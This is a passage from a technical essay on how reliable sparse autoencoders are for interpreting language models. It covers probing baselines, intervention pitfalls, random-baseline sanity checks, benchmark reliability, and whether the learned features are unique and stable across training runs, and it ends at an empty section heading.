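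Researchers can check whether information is really absent by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the raw activation vectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared these probes with probes trained on SAE latents, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when training data was scarce, when labels were noisy, and when the test data differed from the training data. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety-related task in a 2025 update, and announced in its title that the team was giving SAE research lower priority. Most of the clinical comparisons described earlier also favoured raw activations.

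Some studies have found an advantage for SAEs, but its size can depend on the baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss one study in which classifiers built on SAE latents beat a baseline that used only the last token's activation vector. When Kantamneni and colleagues let raw-activation probes combine several tokens, as the SAE probes did, the SAE probes' apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that combining tokens may not explain the whole disagreement between the two studies, because both tried several ways of doing it.

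A probe on raw activations can find information that the latents miss, but it can't show that the model uses that information. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out.

### Edits and the reconstruction error

The obvious way to intervene is to encode the activation vector, change the latent activations from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{z}'$, decode them and give the model the result. But this also removes the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so the total change is

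$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}' - \mathbf{x} = W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z}) - \mathbf{e}$$

Suppose the error makes up 20% of the vector's squared length and the intended edit only 2%. If the two are perpendicular, removing the error accounts for 91% of the squared change. The model's output could then change a lot even if the edited latent had no effect on it.

An *error-preserving* edit avoids this by adding only the intended change to the original vector:

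$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

If $\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z}$, this returns exactly $\mathbf{x}$, which gives researchers an easy check on their code.

However, keeping the error can make an edit too weak. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the encoder gave each of two active features half its true strength, leaving the other half in the error. Setting one latent to zero while keeping the error would remove only half of its feature. The model may also be able to reach the same answer another way, so an edit that doesn't change the model's output is weak evidence that the model ignores a feature.

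Some latents have clear effects on a model's output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B whose directions promote a coherent group of tokens, such as words about freezing. For each latent, they took the text that activated it most, subtracted the latent's contribution from the residual stream and measured how the score of its most promoted token changed. As a control, they repeated this with a latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and whose contribution matched in size, but which promoted no coherent group.

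The selected latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. These effects are causal, but they result partly from how Liu and Deng chose the latents. If a direction aligns with the output weights for a token, subtracting it will usually lower that token's score, even if no later layer uses that direction. Choosing the text that activated each latent most also made the effects as large as possible.

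### Edits that create a new route

An edit can produce the expected output through a route the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a small numerical version of an argument by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation vector has three entries and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives the vector (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while input B gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first entry differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for both, so only the third explains the difference in output.

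If we copy A's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ into B, B's vector becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The direction distinguishes the two inputs, and editing it changes the output as predicted, but the third entry has not changed. The edit took its signal from an entry that does not affect the output and wrote it to one that is normally inactive.

Copying the entries one at a time would expose the problem, because only the third changes the output. In a real model, researchers can separately test the part of a direction that later layers ignore and the part that affects them. They can also check that the edited activations resemble naturally occurring ones.

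The size of an effect can also depend on the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues amplified a group of sentiment latents in Gemma 2 2B. This raised the model's F1 score from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt wording, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. Testing only the first prompt would make these latents look far more important than testing only the second.

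### Error terms in circuits

Some studies go further and map how latents in different layers influence one another and the output. Such a map is called a *circuit*. Let $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}^*$ be a model's activation vectors for two similar sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. Let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers a singular verb, and let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of $m$ at $\mathbf{x}$. For small differences between the vectors,

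$$m(\mathbf{x}^*) - m(\mathbf{x}) \approx \sum_i (z_i^* - z_i)\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{g}\cdot(\mathbf{e}^* - \mathbf{e})$$

Each term in the sum except the last estimates the effect of one latent, and the last estimates the effect of the reconstruction error. A circuit that leaves out this last term can look like a complete explanation even when much of the effect passes through the error.

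*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) keeps the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as separate nodes in its circuits, including those for grammatical agreement. If an error node is important to a behaviour, the latents do not fully explain the behaviour at that point. We can't tell from the node what is missing, because it combines dense signals, missing sparse features and the encoder's mistakes in a single vector.

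### Steering with latents and with raw directions

If SAE latents were the natural units of a model's computation, we might expect them to be especially good for controlling the model. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests this by trying to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines how often answers are in the right language with how relevant they are.

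The simplest method takes the difference between the average activation vectors for two languages and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream. The SAE version does the same with average latent activations, decodes the result and adds the reconstruction error back.

| Method | Average over 32 languages | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between raw activations | 84.5 | 97.6 | 84.6 |
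| Editing language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 96.2 | 83.5 |
| Asking for the language in English | 67.7 | 60.4 | 48.0 |
| Difference between SAE latents | 42.3 | 85.4 | 10.0 |

*CLaS-Bench* suggests reconstruction error as one possible reason for the SAE's low score. Adding the error back rules out damage from inserting an imperfect reconstruction, but the SAE's steering direction could still be incomplete. The two directions are related by

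$$\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{target}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{source}} = W_{\text{dec}}(\bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{target}} - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{source}}) + (\bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{target}} - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{source}})$$

where bars denote averages. The SAE direction leaves out any difference between the languages that lies in the average error. This could be large for languages that were rare in the SAE's training data, which is the benchmark's other suggested explanation and would fit the gap between Chinese and Japanese.

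However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of using SAE latents instead of raw activations. The raw method worked best at layer 20 and the SAE method at layer 25, and SAEs were available for only five of the model's 32 layers. The same nominal strength can also move the activation vector by different distances, because the SAE method scales its difference before decoding it. This SAE method steered less well than a much simpler one, but we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the latents.

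### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

An SAE can use only a few latents per token, so wrong directions might reconstruct activations badly, and a low error would then be evidence that the latents match real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic data with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active in each input, and the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

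In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found only 7% to 9%. (A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct its input from just its first few latents.) Almost all the features that the SAEs found were among the most common.

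When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features.

These inputs were crowded, with many active features relative to the number of dimensions. By a rough estimate that assumes equally common features, about 50 inactive features would have a larger dot product with a given input than a typical active one. Inputs to a language-model SAE with 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions would be about a third as crowded, if the true number of active features were similar. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data could only be harder because real features are correlated, but real data may be easier in that it is less crowded.

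Reconstruction can still help to compare SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran eight SAEs on another synthetic benchmark, SynthSAEBench. Explained variance ranged from 77% to 95%, and the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. The SAEs rank in the same order on both measures, except for one neighbouring pair that is swapped. A higher explained variance than another SAE's may therefore be evidence that an SAE has come closer to the true features, though a high score alone doesn't show that it has found them.

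### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used SAEs with random components as baselines. They fixed either the encoder's or the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, training could change the decoder's directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial value.

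The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents. The probing score is the accuracy of classifiers that each use one latent. The editing test checks whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
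| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline matches them on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, and the partly frozen decoder comes closest on editing. Across three sets of activations and two types of SAE, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20.

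Training can also bring a latent in the partly frozen decoder much closer to a real feature than chance would. A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

Even so, these baselines reveal a serious weakness in the tests. Latents from the partly frozen SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. A frozen decoder can reach a probing score of 0.69, so a score of 0.72 is poor evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions. The gap between trained and random SAEs is more informative than either score alone, so Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines alongside every new type of SAE.

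Benson and colleagues ran a similar comparison on satellite data and found a much larger benefit from learning the directions. With 16 active latents, trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained in one set of vectors, while an SAE with a frozen random decoder left 22%. For a second set, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. Their vectors have only 64 or 128 dimensions, so these results may not carry over to language models.

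Even there, learning the directions did not make the latents more specific to one concept. Among the latents that distinguished at least one type of land better than chance, 88% in the trained SAE and 89% in the frozen one aligned with at most one of 20 groups of concepts. Benson and colleagues attribute these high shares to sparsity, because a latent that is active on 1.6% of pixels can hardly align with many broad concepts. The leading latents were also pieces of the leading principal components, each piece covering one region of the world. The learned directions clearly fit the data better than random ones, but they need not be the units in which the original model represents land.

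### SAEs on untrained transformers

Researchers can randomise the language model instead of the SAE, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and used another language model to explain the latents. These explanations predicted where the latents would be active about as well as explanations of latents from the trained models did.

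A random transformer hasn't learned anything about language, but its input still has structure. Each token has its own embedding, and random layers seem to preserve enough of that structure for an SAE to find. In a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores were much lower.

The latents themselves differed, however. Those from randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we'd expect if they represented more abstract properties. A latent that responds to the word "freezer" is easy to explain in either model, but it mainly reflects the input text. To show that a latent reflects something the model has learned, researchers need to check that it does not also appear in a randomised copy.

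### How reliable the benchmarks are

Many of these tests come from SAEBench, a widely used collection. Chanin checked whether SAEBench scores stay the same when the same SAE is tested twice, improve as an SAE trains, and match known quality on synthetic data.

Two of the tests were very poor measures of SAE quality. *Spurious correlation removal* deletes latents to remove a misleading cue from a classifier. On synthetic data, an artificial SAE with perfect directions and activations scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between quality and score. *Targeted probe perturbation* checks whether deleting latents affects only the intended category. At its standard setting, its scores had almost no correlation with quality. With 500 deletions, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained. These failures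 weaken the earlier evidence against GBA and residualised SAEs, because that evidence came from tests of removing misleading cues.

The most reliable test was the 113-dataset version of probing. Chanin estimates that, with one latent, two single runs must differ by 0.004 for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.035 in the older five-dataset version. Korznikov and colleagues used the older version, and their trained and frozen-decoder SAEs differed by 0.029. They averaged over three runs, which made the comparison more precise, but some of the apparent ties may still be due to noise.

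Chanin also compared four versions of one SAE design, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error is the most consistent way to compare SAEs, but it can't establish that their latents are the right ones.

### The case for an incomplete dictionary

Defenders of SAEs argue that a dictionary can be useful without being complete or exactly right. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for, whereas a probe can only detect a concept that somebody has already labelled. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who cite Peng and colleagues (2025) in support of this kind of exploration, recommend starting with probes to predict something known and with raw directions to control a model's output. They see a better case for SAEs when researchers want a reusable vocabulary for discovery or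 for many different questions.

I find this argument convincing for positive discoveries. If a latent leads researchers to a pattern and they confirm it on new text, the finding stands even if the SAE misses most other features. The work on concept manifolds provides a small example in its unexpected group for scientific uncertainty. A missing latent would be a problem only if someone treated its absence as evidence.

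The satellite SAEs show why such discoveries still need testing. Benson and colleagues picked three latents that seemed to divide woody vegetation into tropical, dry and northern types. For the tropical latent, 80% of the most active locations had a rainforest climate. But when the researchers divided forest areas into random compact regions of similar size, those regions matched climate and biome maps about as well as the latents did. The latents may distinguish parts of the world rather than types of vegetation, and researchers could only find out which with field data.

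SAEs are also biased towards finding common features. In the synthetic experiments, the SAEs missed the rare features. Someone looking for unusual behaviour in a language model may therefore need to train an SAE on text where that behaviour is common, which requires some idea of what to look for.

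## Whether a model has one true set of features

Researchers who test SAEs on synthetic data know which features to look for, but it isn't obvious that a language model has a definite set of features at all. People who speak of a model's *true feature basis* may be making any of four claims:

1. Some features are directions in the space of activation vectors.
2. All features, or nearly all, are directions.
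3. Only one set of directions describes the activation vectors both accurately and sparsely.
4. The model itself computes with that set of directions and no other.

"Basis" is used loosely here, because the set can contain far more directions than the space has dimensions. An SAE latent that tracks Arabic text is evidence that some features are directions, but it provides little evidence about the other three claims.

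### From some features to all of them

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) separated the claim that some features are directions from the claim that all of them are. Smith considered the weaker claim well supported but argued that the stronger one was more often assumed than defended. For example, some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. That plan fails if some features are not directions, because the list would omit them.

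Smith's main objection is a regress. Suppose a model recognises Arabic by activating an Arabic feature. Something must still determine when to activate it, and that can't always be another feature. At some point the model must behave according to a rule without storing it anywhere. A chess program, for example, might move knights correctly without any internal item that stands for how knights move. Smith calls this *tacit representation*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

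In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have said that the hypothesis *is* wrong, and that the view had become much less common. The regress shows that a list of features can't be a complete account of a model, because the list leaves out how the model computes them. But it doesn't show that activation vectors contain anything other than directions. The circular representations of days and months are more direct evidence against the claim that each feature is a single direction.

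Even if every feature were a direction, some features might be hard to interpret. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The variable has a clear role inside the program, but someone who sees only the input and output would struggle to identify it.

### Directions in the data and directions in the computation

An accurate description of a model's activation vectors need not match how the model uses them. Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) illustrates this with an imaginary space in which sentences with similar meanings lie close together. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. The space would contain a "blue" cluster and a "boat" cluster, but these would be a consequence of how the space is organised, not its building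 blocks. If training an SAE resembles clustering, SAEs could work well even if the model doesn't compute with the directions they find.

Mendel's evidence is that the placement of feature directions carries information. The days of the week lie in order around a circle, and maps of SAE latents show related latents close together. The superposition hypothesis explains why features can't all be perpendicular, but otherwise treats their placement as unimportant. A list of features with arbitrary directions would lose the information in their placement. One reader objected that a full table of correlations between features would preserve most of the geometry. Mendel accepts that better reconstruction and clearer latents would weaken the case for rival theories.

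A model could also use two sets of directions at once. For example, it might represent 1,000 dishes in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes stand for properties such as sweetness and price. One part of the next layer reads the direction for a particular dish to recall where it comes from, while another reads the sweetness axis to predict whether a child would like the dish. The activation vector can be written as a sum of dish directions or as a sum of property directions, but adding the two sums together would count everything twice. With a dictionary of dishes, the sweetness calculation looks like a thousand small connections, and with a dictionary of properties, the recall of facts is also split into many small connections.

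Interpretability researchers disagree about such cases. Some argue that the properties are the real units and each dish is just a common combination of them. That is a reasonable way to describe the activation vectors, but it doesn't make fact recall any simpler to describe.

### How sparsity can single out axes

Whether only one set of directions fits the data is partly a mathematical question. If 100 features have perpendicular directions and each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then a token measured along those directions has one nonzero entry on average.

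If the axes are rotated to an arbitrary position, a vector that used to lie along one axis has a component along all 100 new ones, so every token with at least one active feature needs 100 nonzero entries. About 63% of tokens have an active feature, which raises the average from 1 nonzero entry per token to 63. Both sets of axes reconstruct the vectors perfectly, but the original set gives a far sparser description.

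An L1 penalty also favours the original axes. A single feature of strength $a$ has a total activation of $a$ along its own axis. Rotating the axes by an angle $\theta$ within a plane changes the total to $a(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$, up to 41% more.

This fails for an isotropic Gaussian signal. In $r$ dimensions, its probability density is

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{r/2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

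The density of this signal depends only on the vector's length, so a rotation doesn't change it. Suppose a method could recover the model's axes from this signal. If the model used rotated axes instead, the data would have the same distribution, so the method would still return the original axes, which would now be wrong. No method that uses only the activation vectors can avoid this, however much data it has.

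If the variance differs between directions, the principal components are well defined, but they need not be the directions the model uses. Let $\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{s}$, where the entries of $\mathbf{s}$ are independent standard normal variables and the columns of $A$ are the model's directions. For any rotation $R$, $A\mathbf{s}$ and $AR\mathbf{s}$ have the same distribution, so $A$ can't be distinguished from $AR$ using the data.

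A reader of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* argued similarly that, in experiments with known features, two features span a plane with infinitely many perpendicular bases, and the experimenters' choice of basis cannot be recovered from the SAE's training data. That holds if the points form a round cloud, but in some datasets the basis can be recovered. If the two features' strengths vary independently from zero upwards, the points fill only the region between the two directions, and the edges of that region mark the original axes.

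### Dense signals with visible axes

Dense signals can still have identifiable axes. Suppose two independent signals are present on every token, and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The points fill a square whose sides are parallel to the axes. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method that looks for independent signals instead of sparse ones, can recover these axes.

A sparsity penalty favors the wrong axes here. The average total activation is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ along the true axes but 0.94 along the square's diagonals, the lowest value for any pair of perpendicular axes. An SAE limited to such pairs and trained with an L1 penalty would learn the diagonals in every run, so its latents would be reproducible but would not match the true axes.

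When a signal is Gaussian, the model's weights may still identify features that the activations don't. If the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{x})$ and $\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_2\cdot\mathbf{x})$, the directions $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ matter to the model even though the distribution of $\mathbf{x}$ doesn't single them out. This fits Stefan Heimersheim's requirement, in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, that true features should be a property of the model's weights and recognisable without the full dataset.

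Sometimes the weights don't determine a preferred set of axes either. The nullspace latents in Gemma 2 2B seem to control the model's confidence through the length of the activation vector. That length is the same in any set of perpendicular axes, so no set is the true one for this use of the subspace.

### When the sparse description is unique

Sparse data can reveal feature directions because different combinations of features occupy different subspaces. For example, if three features are perpendicular and exactly two are active on every input, with varying strengths, the data lie in three planes. Each pair of planes intersects in a line, and those three lines are the feature directions. If features 1 and 2 always occurred together, the data would lie in a single plane, and there would be no intersections to distinguish their directions.

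In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a general result of this kind. Their theorem assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ features with non-negative strengths, and it requires two other conditions.

The first condition keeps the directions from being too entangled. If the columns of $A$ are the feature directions, there must be a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

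$$\|A\mathbf{v}\|_2 \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\|_2$$

for every list $\mathbf{v}$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. The number is $2K$ because the difference between two codes with $K$ active features each has at most $2K$ nonzero entries. If both codes produced the same vector, $A$ would send their difference to zero, so the difference would itself have to be zero.

This is compatible with a lot of superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites classical results that roughly a constant times $K\log(M/K)$ dimensions are enough to recover the strengths of $K$ active features out of $M$ if decoding can be nonlinear. For 64 active features out of a million, $K\log(M/K)$ is about 620. A vector can therefore determine its features uniquely even if no linear readout can extract them.

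The other condition, richness, requires that every combination of $K$ features occur, with strengths that vary enough not to fit inside finitely many lower-dimensional slices.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary that meets the same entanglement condition can reproduce the vectors exactly with fewer active latents. Any dictionary that reproduces them exactly with the same $M$ and $K$ has the same directions, though possibly in a different order. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ active latents on some input.

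An example from Smith's essay shows why the strengths have to vary. A model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, but a wide SAE could learn one latent for each of the nine combinations. If "red" and "triangle" always have strength 1, a single latent can represent red triangles exactly, and the nine-latent dictionary is sparser because each input activates one latent instead of two. The nine-latent dictionary stops being exact when the two strengths vary independently, because one direction can't reproduce every mixture of them.

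Language models surely violate strict richness. A token can't be the word "short" without starting with "s", so some combinations of features never occur. The theorem also doesn't cover a dense subspace, because richness requires inputs on which those dimensions are inactive. Peng and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't prove that such features exist. It proves only that they are unique if they exist and meet its conditions.

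Real SAEs also have fewer latents than there are features, and they don't reconstruct activations perfectly. Peng and colleagues prove a *recovery principle* for such SAEs. If one is trained to near-optimal error with a suitable sparsity level, it approximately recovers the most common features first. This requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, although a separate theorem covers features nested inside broader ones.

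### How often latents recur

The main evidence against a unique set comes from training SAEs repeatedly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights between runs. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both matchings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B. SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42%.

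Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were still interpretable. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent it was paired with in another SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a universal list of features.

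Gerasimov and colleagues looked at the question latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but latents tended towards the extremes, and most either recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The proportions depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% |
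|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

In the main TopK setting, the unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Deleting four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still worsened reconstruction and the model's loss much less. Automatic explanations of unstable latents often mentioned word fragments, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases.

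Although the individual latents changed between runs, the subspace they spanned largely recurred. Some overlap would be expected by chance because the subspace was large. Its effective dimension was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of any given direction. Better evidence of shared structure is that the leading directions of the subspace from one run also captured the unstable latents from other runs well. This suggests that the runs have some structure in common but divide it into latents differently.

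In a control that used activations from a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic interpretability scores could still be high. So the stability in the trained model depends on something the model learned, not only on how the SAE was trained.

### More data and wider dictionaries

If SAE runs learn different latents because they train on too little data, more data should make the latents more similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference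 at 25 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct well long before its latents stabilize.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on part of the data converge to the same latents as SAEs trained on all of it, but only under four assumptions. One of these is that the best solution is unique, so the study can't show that the latents would eventually become unique. Their match rates may also be higher than independent runs would give. In two of their three examples, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which is extremely unlikely among thousands of latents unless the two runs began with the same random weights.

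Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell from 9.8% at one billion tokens to about 8%, where it levelled off. Longer training alone therefore seems unlikely to remove the instability in their setting.

Another test is to change the dictionary's width. If dictionaries contained canonical units, a wider one should keep a narrower one's latents and add new ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE by adding new information, which means that the smaller SAE was incomplete. Others mostly replaced latents it already had. The team also trained SAEs on the latent directions of another SAE and found that many split further. For example, a latent for Einstein split into directions for "scientist", "Germany"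 and "famous person".

Peng and colleagues report much more agreement. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which summarise a whole text in one vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Some broad features disappeared at middle widths, as expected from feature splitting, but returned in wider SAEs. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while principal component analysis usually found no shared components, and at most 15%.

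These results conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues asked whether a small dictionary's latents survive, and those should mostly be the common features. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared percentage falls as dictionaries widen, but wider dictionaries also contain more rare latents. The number of shared latents can rise even as the percentage falls, since 30% of 131,000 is more than an entire dictionary of 33,000. The 70% may also not carry over to language models' internal layers. An embedding mainly has to capture what a text is about, whereas a token's vector in the middle of a language model also carries position, massive activations and unfinished calculations.

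### What disagreement between runs can prove

Disagreement between runs shows that no unique set of features exists, that SAE training doesn't reliably find it, or both, but it doesn't show which. The training problem has many local optima, and Paulo and Belrose give this as the mathematical reason for the disagreement.

The training objective also has a large effect on stability. In the table above, L1 SAEs are far more stable than TopK SAEs, and Delisle and Tan made the most important latents in GPT-2 reproducible just by adding a magnitude penalty. The model was the same in each comparison, so the instability of TopK SAEs can't be direct evidence about the model's features.

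A dictionary that is too small would also cause disagreement between runs. Suppose a model has a million rare features that are equally useful for reconstruction, and each SAE has room for 10,000 of them. If each run learns a random 10,000, two runs will share only about 1% of these latents, even though every latent is a true feature. This explanation is consistent with unstable latents activating rarely, but it doesn't explain why they tend to lie in a shared subspace.

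Gerasimov and colleagues showed with synthetic data that unstable latents can coexist with true features. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. All 100 directions were real, because they had generated the data from them. They partly recovered the 20 by grouping inputs on which just one unstable latent was active, so the data contained information about those directions that the SAEs had failed to use.

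Smith wrote in a comment on the essay that a strong version of the feature hypothesis predicts convergence on ground-truth features, and that there was no evidence of this even in toy models. In the later synthetic test where every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the features, but other types of SAE failed on the same data. The method can therefore cause a failure to converge even when a true set of features exists.

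Agreement between SAEs can also mislead. Google's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Another group had used those SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the good matches depended on the shared seed. A shared objective can also produce agreement, as in the square example, where it would favour the diagonals in every run. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that recurrence alone does not validate a latent's meaning.

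Agreement between SAEs would be most informative if they found the same latent despite differences in random initialisation, text, width and SAE type, but did not find it in a randomised model. Different studies have tested parts of this on different models. A latent that passed all these tests would be a good candidate for a real feature, but researchers would still need to check whether the model uses it in its computation.

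### Subspaces as the basic unit

If individual directions are unstable, researchers can treat the whole subspace as the unit of analysis. This avoids the rotation problem because a subspace is the same whichever axes describe it. Evidence for this approach includes the recurring subspaces in GPT-2 and the curved features that groups of latents recover better than single latents do.

But researchers still have to decide where one subspace ends and the next begins. The earlier definition of an irreducible feature splits a signal wherever its parts are independent. A 100-dimensional isotropic Gaussian has independent parts along any set of perpendicular axes, so the definition allows infinitely many ways to split it. Treating all 100 dimensions as one unit avoids an arbitrary choice but explains little about what they represent.

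### Steps in the computation

Each transcoder latent reads one direction in a component's input and writes another to its output, so the basic unit is a step in the computation rather than part of a stored vector.

This can identify axes that the activations alone can't. Suppose an isotropic Gaussian signal enters a feed-forward block that computes

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_j \mathbf{v}_j\,\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

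The input has no preferred axes, but the output changes slope wherever $\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}$ crosses zero. Someone who can see both input and output can locate these changes and work out the directions $\mathbf{w}_j$.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that transcoder latents scored significantly higher for interpretability than sparse autoencoder latents when both were trained on the same model and data. Adding a linear path from the transcoder's input to its output, which handles part of the map without using any latents, reduced the error without making the latents less interpretable. This path is a version of the free dense channel described earlier.

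A transcoder's higher interpretability scores don't show that its latents match the steps the block actually computes, especially since SAEs can score well on transformers with random weights. Training a transcoder also requires choosing a width and sparsity level and starts from random weights, so different runs could disagree for the same reasons that SAE runs do. Some latents in the large cross-layer transcoder described earlier were also dense, so changing the training target doesn't by itself make every latent sparse.

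### Pieces of the weights

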